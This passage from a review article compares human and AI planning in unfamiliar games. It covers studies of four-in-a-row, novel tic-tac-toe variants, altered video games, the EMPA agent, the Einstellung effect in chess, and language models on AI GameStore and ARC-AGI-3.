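So planning improves with practice, but paying attention to what is already on the board matters about as much. The two may be connected, because stronger players were better at remembering the patterns that the program uses to score positions, and the researchers suggest that recognising patterns faster leaves time to examine more positions. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, discusses whether expertise comes mostly from pattern recognition or from looking ahead. If the researchers are right, pattern recognition makes looking ahead possible.

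The estimated depth is uncertain. The fitted values were mostly between 4 and 6 moves, higher than players report or earlier studies found. One reason for the high values is that the program often keeps searching after its choice has settled. When the researchers made it stop sooner, the estimates fell, but they still rose as players practiced.

When people had 20 seconds per move instead of 5, their estimated planning depth rose but they played no better. According to the fitted program, they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled the benefit of planning deeper. That may be true, or the fitting method may not reliably distinguish deeper planning from more careless planning, although tests of the method suggest that it can.

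Another way to measure planning is to design puzzles that a shallow plan can't solve. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people trace a path through a grid to collect gems without visiting any point twice. In some puzzles, always going to the nearest gem leads to a dead end, and a player has to plan as many as eight gems ahead.

### Playing a game for the first time

The four-in-a-row players had time to practise. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on what people do without practice, with over 1,000 participants and 121 board games, nearly all of them new to the participants. The games are variations on tic-tac-toe that differ in board size and the length of the winning line. Some have odder rules, such as counting only diagonal lines, letting the second player start with two pieces,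 or making the player who completes a line lose.

In the first experiment, 238 people judged games they had never played. They read the rules, thought for at least a minute, and estimated the chance of a draw and the chance that the first player would win if there was no draw. The researchers combined the two answers into an expected payoff for the first player:

P(no draw) × [P(win | no draw) − P(loss | no draw)].

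If someone expects a draw 20% of the time and thinks the first player will win 75% of the other games, the payoff is 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.4. A fair game has a payoff of 0.

The researchers' model of a beginner looks only one step ahead. It gives each possible move points for extending the player's own line, blocking the opponent's line and being near the centre. When four in a row wins, the points for lines are as follows.

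| What the move does | Points |
|---|---|
| Completes the player's own four | 32 |
| Stops the opponent from completing four | 16 |
| Makes a line of three | 8 |
| Stops the opponent from making three | 5.7 |

A move near the centre gets between 1 and 2 extra points. The model then picks a move at random, but moves with more points are much more likely to be picked. To assess whether a game is fair, the model plays it against itself six times in this way and uses the results.

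The table compares this model with others. R² is the share of the variation in people's average judgements that a model accounts for.

| Model | R² |
|---|---|
| One step ahead, six imagined games | 0.81 |
| Search about five moves deep | 0.65 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.60 |
| One step ahead, always taking the top-scoring move | 0.53 |
| Random moves | 0.47 |

The Monte Carlo tree search in this comparison has no neural network and evaluates moves by playing random games to the end. It plays almost perfectly, which makes it a poor model of beginners, whose judgements were reasonable but often wrong. The one-step model's predictions of people's judgements have little room to improve, since even one half of the participants' judgements predicted the other half's with an R² of only 0.82.

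*People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games* (Zhang, Collins and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives evidence that participants did imagine games. Many used a practice board on the screen to play against an imaginary opponent, often badly. The evidence that each person imagined about six games is less direct. The researchers chose six because it makes the model's judgements vary about as much as people's do. If everyone imagined hundreds of games, their estimates would be nearly identical.

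To study how people play games as well as how they judge them, Collins and colleagues had 302 people play 40 of the new games and tic-tac-toe against each other, once each. The one-step model explained their moves best in 37 of the 41 games. On average, it gave people's moves about 1.7 times the probability that the deep-search model did. Deeper models did about as well as the one-step model near the end of a game, perhaps because fewer moves are left to consider.

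The comparison put the deep-search model at some disadvantage. Its search depth came from van Opheusden's practised players, and when it finds a forced win it gives its chosen move a probability close to 1, so it predicts badly whenever a person misses the win. Part of its poor fit may therefore come from too much certainty rather than too much depth. However, when the researchers let the one-step model search deeper, it matched people's fairness judgements less well, which makes it more likely that beginners look only a short way ahead.

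Beginners in a new game therefore seem to rely more on understanding the goal than on deep planning. Someone who knows that four in a row wins can see which moves make progress, even on a board they have never seen, whereas KataGo's value network has to learn this from results. A person may handle an unfamiliar position better because they know from the rules what to look for, and may need to look only one move ahead to find it.

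The model leaves unexplained how people use a game's rules to judge their progress, because the researchers wrote the scoring themselves. They based it partly on earlier studies of similar games, and most people have played tic-tac-toe, so people's sense of progress may come from experience rather than the rules. Games in which completing a line loses are a better test of whether people can work out a goal from the rules, because the habit of building lines can make them lose. The one-step model fitted people's moves poorly in some of these games, and nobody knows what people were doing instead.

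Practised players also plan far deeper than beginners, at four to six moves compared with one step. People may start planning deeper within their first few games. The first session in the four-in-a-row study included about 20 games, so it can't show what people did in the first one. The gap may also come from the different ways of measuring. Researchers could test these explanations by fitting both models to the same people from their first game to their hundredth.

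### Removing what people already know

In many video games, players have to guess the goal from what they see, rather than read it in the rules as they would for a board game. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They told players which keys to press but not what the goal was. They changed the pictures or the controls to stop players from using different kinds of prior knowledge, and had 120 new people play each version.

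| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Whole picture turned on its side, so things fall sideways | about 3 |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 |
| Objects look like plain coloured blocks | 4.3 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 |
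| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| The same, and every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 |
| All visual clues about objects removed | 20 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were shown as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 people did. People had been using the pictures to work out the goal.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that general knowledge, such as that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike, is more useful than specific facts, such as that keys open doors. The table supports this, but the changes weren't all tested separately. The version with decoys also hides what the objects mean, so it should be compared with the plain blocks, and the decoys added 3.4 minutes to that version. Making every platform look different added 2.9 minutes to the version that already disguised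 the empty space.

With all the visual clues gone, people died 40 times on average, compared with about three times in the original game, and their movements looked almost random. Many gave up, even after the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. Some said they could finish only by memorising the game.

People might have struggled with the altered games because the pictures were harder to look at. To test this, the researchers trained a reinforcement learning agent on smaller versions of the game. The agent took about as long to learn without meaningful pictures, distinct objects or recognisable platforms as it did with them. Only the version in which similar things looked different slowed it down, to nearly half its usual speed. The researchers think this slowdown occurred because convolutional networks already treat similar-looking parts of a picture alike. Since the agent never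 had common sense, the results suggest that most of the extra difficulty for people came from being unable to use theirs.

That lack put the agent at a disadvantage from the start. In a simple version of the game, people needed about 3,000 key presses, while the agent needed about 4 million.

### Learning Atari games in minutes

People also learn real Atari games quickly. In *Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017), people spent at least 15 minutes playing one of four games they had never tried. The researchers picked two games that people play better than a fully trained agent and two that the agent plays better. In three of the four, people reached the level of DeepMind's professional game tester within the 15 minutes. In all four, they needed only a few minutes to pass the score that an improved version of DQN reached after 115 hours of play.

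The comparison favours people somewhat, because the graphs show each person's best score so far, which one lucky game can raise permanently. It also doesn't account for the years people have spent learning to see. Because of this second problem, the researchers also compared how fast people and the agent improved from the same score, and people still improved much faster.

They then tested what helps beginners at Frostbite, where the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. The scores are averages for people's first game.

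| Preparation | First-game score |
|---|---|
| None | 356 |
| None, with the animals blurred | 417 |
| Watched someone play for 86 seconds | 1,144 |
| Read the instruction manual | 1,848 |

People normally needed about five minutes of practice to reach 1,000 points, so the manual saved them at least that much. It explained the goal and what the objects do, information a person can use straight away. The people who played the altered Atari games had that advantage too.

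Blurring the animals in Frostbite made no clear difference, whereas hiding the meaning of objects in Dubey's game more than doubled completion times. Differences between the experiments could help explain these results. Players could still recognise the ice, water and igloo in Frostbite, and knowing about real birds doesn't help much because the game's birds push the player around. In Dubey's game, keys and ladders work as people expect. The Frostbite scores also varied so much that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

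### A program that learns the rules and plans with them

If people learn quickly because they work out a game's rules, a program that does the same should learn quickly too. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) presents such a program, EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent), which works in a cycle.

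1. **Explore.** EMPA looks for kinds of object that it hasn't yet seen touch each other, and plans how to bring them together.
2. **Model.** It compares possible sets of rules by how well they explain everything it has seen. The rules cover how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what wins or loses the game. One possible rule is that the player wins when no blue objects are left.
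3. **Plan.** It uses the most probable set of rules to imagine the results of different actions, and looks for a sequence that wins or teaches it something new. It gives itself extra rewards for reaching subgoals, such as getting a key, and for moving closer to them.

The researchers tested EMPA on 90 small video games and compared it with 300 people. Every object was a plain block of colour, so the people couldn't use what they knew about keys or monsters, and nobody told them the goals. The researchers measured efficiency by combining the share of levels a player won with the number of actions it took. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of the games.

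In Butterflies, one of the games, the player has to catch butterflies before they touch all the cocoons. Double DQN learned to win the first four levels in about 20,000 steps, but it hadn't won the fifth after a million. The obstacles in that level are arranged slightly differently, which was enough to make the learned policy fail. EMPA won all five levels within 1,000 steps, and people had no trouble with the new arrangement either.

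A different arrangement of obstacles changes the best route but not the rules. EMPA can use the rules it learned on earlier levels to plan a new route, even if it has never seen a similar level. This is good evidence that learning the rules and planning with them can make up for training that covers too few situations.

Planning mattered more here than in the new board games. When the researchers removed EMPA's subgoals or other planning aids, it couldn't finish even one level of some games. In many of these games, the player has to do several things in the right order before anything good happens, such as pushing boxes into holes to reach a key that opens an exit. Looking one step ahead isn't enough to find that sequence. In a game of making lines, by contrast, the player can see progress after every move. People seem to need more planning when they can't see whether they are getting closer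 to the goal.

The researchers gave EMPA a lot of help, though. It received a list of objects with their positions and collisions, so it didn't have to recognise them from pixels. It also received the language in which the games' rules are written. With just ten kinds of object, that language allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games. Finding the right one is a real achievement, but the right one was nearly always among them. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work as well in games that fit its assumptions less closely.

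EMPA's success also doesn't prove that people learn the same way. EMPA moved towards particular objects much as people did, and both quickly learned to avoid deadly ones. But the agent sometimes kept looking for new ways to win after it had found one, while people usually used the one they knew.

### When experience hides a better move

Reusing a solution that works saves effort but can stop people from noticing a better one. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, showed chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked for the shortest. One was a well-known five-move smothered mate, in which a player sacrifices the queen so that the enemy king's own pieces block its escape. The other was less familiar but took three moves. Players who missed the three-move mate then saw the same position with one bishop moved, which made the smothered mate impossible.

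| Players | Found the shorter mate with both available | Found it with the familiar mate removed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 grandmasters | 100% | not tested |
| 6 international masters | 50% | 100% |
| 11 masters | 18% | 100% |
| 11 candidate masters | 0% | 100% |

All the players were capable of finding the three-move mate, but the familiar mate made it harder to find. Bilalić and colleagues estimate that this effect made strong players perform like players about three standard deviations weaker, whom they would normally beat almost every time. Other experts underestimated the effect. When 12 of them saw both solutions, they guessed that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one.

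All the players noticed the smothered mate first and said they then looked for a shorter solution. Those who failed to find one gave up after eight or nine seconds, although they had unlimited time. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, a 2010 review by the same researchers, describes an experiment that tracked the eyes of another group of candidate masters. These players also said they were looking for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the smothered mate. A tree search can fail in a similar way when a high prior makes it keep visiting the same move.

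The mistake did not change the result for these players, since checkmate in five moves wins the game just as checkmate in three does. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested whether 17 experts and 17 unrated club players would play a familiar move even when it was bad. When the familiar move was good but not the best, eight players in each group chose it. When it was a blunder, none of the experts and a minority of the club players did.

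This suggests that people check a familiar idea before acting on it, and that they catch serious mistakes more reliably than small ones. KataGo's search also catches serious mistakes when the damage comes quickly, but not when it comes 100 moves later. The chess blunders may have been easy to spot because they lost material or badly weakened the player's position. Also, only one position had a good familiar move and three had blunders, so differences between the positions could explain part of the result.

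People can also keep using a familiar method when a better one is available. In a 1942 experiment that Bilalić and colleagues describe, Abraham Luchins gave people puzzles about measuring water with three jugs. The first five puzzles all had the same long solution. Suppose the jugs in a later puzzle hold 23, 49 and 3 litres and the goal is 20. Someone who has learned the long method fills the 49-litre jug, then pours out 23 litres once and 3 litres twice. Filling the 23-litre jug and pouring out 3 litres is much quicker. Over 80% of people missed short solutions of this kind.

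Luchins then gave them a puzzle that only the short method could solve, and 64% failed, compared with 5% of a group that hadn't practised the long method. After five puzzles, people had learned a shortcut much like the ones that agents learn.

Experts can have similar trouble when the rules change. In a 1989 study by Frensch and Sternberg, bridge players played against a computer under altered rules. Deep changes hurt experts more than beginners, although the experts still played better overall. Bilalić and colleagues point out that changing the rules makes a new game, so the result doesn't show that experts are inflexible in the game they know.

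Common sense can mislead people too. Dubey and colleagues made a simple game with a robot and a princess and hid extra rewards in the empty space. All 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Games made for people

People do well in most video games partly because the designers are also people and have the same ideas about what objects are and how they behave. A designer who draws a ladder, for example, expects the player to climb it. The experiments can't show how well people would do in games that weren't designed for people.

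Plain coloured blocks remove only some of this advantage. In EMPA's games, things of the same colour still behave alike, objects affect each other only by touching, and the same contact always has the same result. Even young children expect the world to work this way. Collins and colleagues chose games they could explain in a sentence or two, which they describe as new games within a familiar genre.

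These experiments also do not put people in the kinds of situations that defeat strong agents. The last level of Butterflies looks like a small change to a person. A fair test would also include changes that look large to a person but are small for a network.

Dubey and colleagues made one such game by removing all the visual clues, reversing gravity and scrambling the keys. They found it extremely hard to finish, although they had designed it and had played an earlier version hundreds of times. They couldn't compare their play with an agent's, because even the original game was too large for the agents of 2018 to solve.

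## Models with broad knowledge given unfamiliar games

Nearly all the agents discussed so far were trained on a single game, so their failures could come from how such systems learn or from how narrow their training is. Large language models help separate these two causes. They train on vast amounts of text, and vision-language models also train on pictures, so they can read a game's rules and have already learned that keys open doors. Many can also write out long reasoning before choosing a move.

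These models play every game with the same weights, which Luo and colleagues distinguish from reusing a training method. DreamerV3, for example, learned more than 150 tasks with the same training settings but trained a new network for each.

### Chess learned from lists of moves

Language models learn by predicting what comes next in a sequence. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested whether this training teaches a network the rules of chess. They trained 24 small networks on move lists, some from games by people or chess programs and others from games of random legal moves. Some networks also learned to predict every legal move or report where each piece stood.

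On ordinary test games, the networks with the most training data chose a legal move between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. An adversary then played White against each network, starting from 1,000 openings in the network's training games. It always chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. The adversary succeeded if the network ever played an illegal move.

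None of the 24 networks had fully learned the rules. One trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of its games against the adversary. If 0.25% of its moves had been illegal regardless of the position, it would have made at least one illegal move in only about 16% of games in which it made 70 moves. The adversary was therefore steering it into positions it handled especially badly.

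A network trained on 16 million human games failed less often, in a little under 40% of games with familiar openings. Its failure rate rose to 67% when games began with 20 random legal moves instead, and to 86% with 60. Many of the networks also became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training, although the rules don't change after that point.

When the networks trained on the most data chose an illegal move, a simple classifier could usually still recover enough of the board from their internal state to show that the move was illegal. Like Leela in its failed puzzles, these networks had computed useful information that didn't determine their move.

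Bad play in rare situations can therefore occur without reinforcement learning or self-play. But these networks had only 86 million weights, were trained only on chess, and never received the rules in words. Researchers have to test models with broad knowledge to find out what that knowledge adds.

### A hundred remade phone games

In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models 100 small games based on popular ones. The researchers started with more than 7,000 games from the charts of Apple's App Store and the PC store Steam, and kept those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then helped select games that would work as short, scored browser games and that, unlike poker, didn't need special knowledge.

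Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote a new version of each game. Automatic tests caught bugs, and then a person played the game and asked for changes until it worked well. The process took about half an hour per game.

The 106 human participants played ten games each, for two minutes per game, so about 11 people played each game. Seven models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played every game three times. The models respond too slowly for live play, so the game paused after each second while the model chose its next actions. For each choice, the model received a description of the game, recent screenshots and actions, and its own notes.

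A model's score on each game was

100 × (model's score) / (median human score),

with anything below 1 raised to 1. Ying and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies all 100 together and takes the hundredth root. The best model got 8.5, and the top six were too close to rank.

That average combines very different results. The models achieved almost nothing on 30–40% of the games and reached 10–30% of the human median on most of the others. They even beat the median person on a few easy games where carrying out a simple strategy quickly was enough. A model with a similar split, scoring 25 on two-thirds of the games and 1 on the rest, would have a geometric mean of 25^(2/3) × 1^(1/3), which is also about 8.5.

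To find out why the models failed, three people rated how much each game requires each of seven abilities. The models did worst on games that need memory, planning, or working out how the game behaves. Slow reactions weren't the main problem, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games that need little timing.

The evidence about particular abilities is weaker. A game that needs a lot of memory may also need planning, and scores fell sharply as games demanded more abilities at once. The games also differ in many other ways, so the ratings can't show which demand caused a failure.

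### Written plans in four-in-a-row

Language models offer a more direct way to study planning, because they often write down the moves they consider. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (May 2026), Chen, Li and colleagues had 27 models play the same four-in-a-row game that van Opheusden and colleagues used. The models received the rules and the current board as text. Each pair of models played four games, for a total of 1,404.

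The analysis covers the 14 models whose full reasoning was available. It excludes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which also played, because some companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning. For each turn, another language model turned the written reasoning into a tree. If a model wrote that it could play in the centre and that its opponent might then block on the left or the right, the tree had one branch for the centre move, and that branch split in two. The researchers checked these trees against ones people had made by hand.

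The deepest line in a model's tree was 1.8 moves long on average, counting both players' moves, and no model averaged more than 3.5. The estimate for practised people is 4 to 6 moves. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Chen and colleagues counted moves the models wrote down, while the human figure comes from fitting a program to people's choices.

Models that considered more first moves won more often. Once the researchers accounted for this, looking further ahead made no clear difference. To find out why, they tested how well different uses of the tree predicted the models' choices. One formula gives each first move the value

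(1 − γ) × (score of the position right after the move) + γ × (value after the opponent's best reply).

If γ is 1, only the positions at the ends of the written lines count. If γ is 0, the player ignores everything after its own move, which Chen and colleagues call **myopic** planning. Suppose move A scores 5 at first but 1 after the best reply, while move B scores 3 and then 2. B is better when γ is above two-thirds, but a myopic player picks A even after writing out both replies.

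The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. When the myopic and full-tree rules predicted different moves, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. Van Opheusden and colleagues found the opposite for people playing this game.

The researchers also deleted parts of three models' reasoning and had the models choose again. Removing everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32%, 39% and 60% of turns. When the researchers put back only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in between 2.5% and 4.5% of turns. Restoring the deeper analysis too made little difference.

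This is good evidence that the models didn't need most of the deeper analysis they had written, though they may have used some of it. A paragraph that introduces a move may already include a judgment of it based on the later analysis, and the network may look ahead internally, as Leela's does.

The models chose their moves somewhat like human beginners, who also seem to look only one step ahead in a new game. The models' written reasoning, however, looked more like an expert's. Reading the rules let them play a game they may have had little practice at, but it didn't make them plan deeply.

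### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026, does not give players the rules of its games. At each step, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of allowed actions, and must work out which cells form an object, what the actions do and how to win. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, describes the games as relying only on core knowledge, meaning basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry. Learned facts, such as that keys open doors, are therefore little help.

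The score depends on how many actions a model takes to finish each level, compared with people playing for the first time. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

Scores rose from almost zero to the maximum in eight months, but they depend heavily on what information the model retains. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard set-up carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The table draws on ARC Prize's *Results*, its page on *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal's (2026) news report on ARC Prize's December announcement.

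| Model | Release or test, 2026 | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The best models can now work out an unfamiliar game of this kind and win it at least as efficiently as people. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This makes it hard to argue that learned systems in general can't handle situations they weren't trained on.

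Memory accounts for much of the remaining difference between the two set-ups. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official test in July discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level under the official set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its earlier reasoning.

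More reasoning before each action helped GPT-6 Astra mainly when its memory was poor. In the Standard set-up, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The models in AI GameStore also depended on their own notes, so some of their trouble with memory may have come from the set-up. The AI GameStore scores are also from 2025 models, so they are weak evidence of how the models in the lower half of this table would perform.

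ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra writes down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and uses them to track the game and plan. Zeng and colleagues built a similar method into a program around the model. The model writes the rules as code, checks the code's predictions against what has happened so far, and plans by running the code.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games in July with this method and 13% without it, using the same weights. The comparison slightly overstates the method's benefit, because any game that scored below 80 was run again at a higher reasoning setting and the better score counted. Even so, the model could clearly play much better than it did when it scored 13%.

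The cycle of exploring, modelling and planning is much like that of EMPA, the program that learned the rules of small video games. But EMPA's designers gave it a list of objects and a language for describing rules, while these models started with a grid of colours. The agents trained on a single Atari game had no comparable way to revise what they had learned when the cars stopped.

Broad training alone isn't enough. Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's original set of still puzzles, but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. A good method can partly make up for the shortfall. Tufa Labs came first in an ARC Prize contest that ran until 30 June, using a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code. Faisal reports that the team later won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.6%.

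### How new is a new game?

Researchers can list every game that KataGo trained on, but companies don't fully disclose the training data for leading language models. A game that looks new to outside researchers may therefore have been in the model's training data.

The AI GameStore games are new programs, but people rated their mechanics as very similar to the originals (86 out of 100, against 17 for unrelated games). Ying and colleagues keep 90% of their games private, which stops models from memorising those versions, but the models' training data may still include descriptions of the originals. Chen and colleagues chose four-in-a-row because much less has been written about it than about chess, though it still resembles tic-tac-toe.

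ARC-AGI-3 has the strongest protection because the games behind its official scores are hidden, but a model can still benefit from practice on similar games, including the public ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) argued in January that models at the time reasoned well only where their training had given them enough knowledge, and that this created new forms of contamination even when the test questions stayed secret. Outsiders can't tell how much of the later rise in scores came from practice on similar games and how much from better general reasoning.

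If practice on similar games explains much of their success, broad models may be handling rare situations because their training covers far more of them, and they could still fail in a game unlike anything in that training. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the key question is how robust the model's rule-building is. None of these tests of broad models used an opponent designed to find their weaknesses, though such opponents exposed failures in chess networks that had looked nearly perfect.
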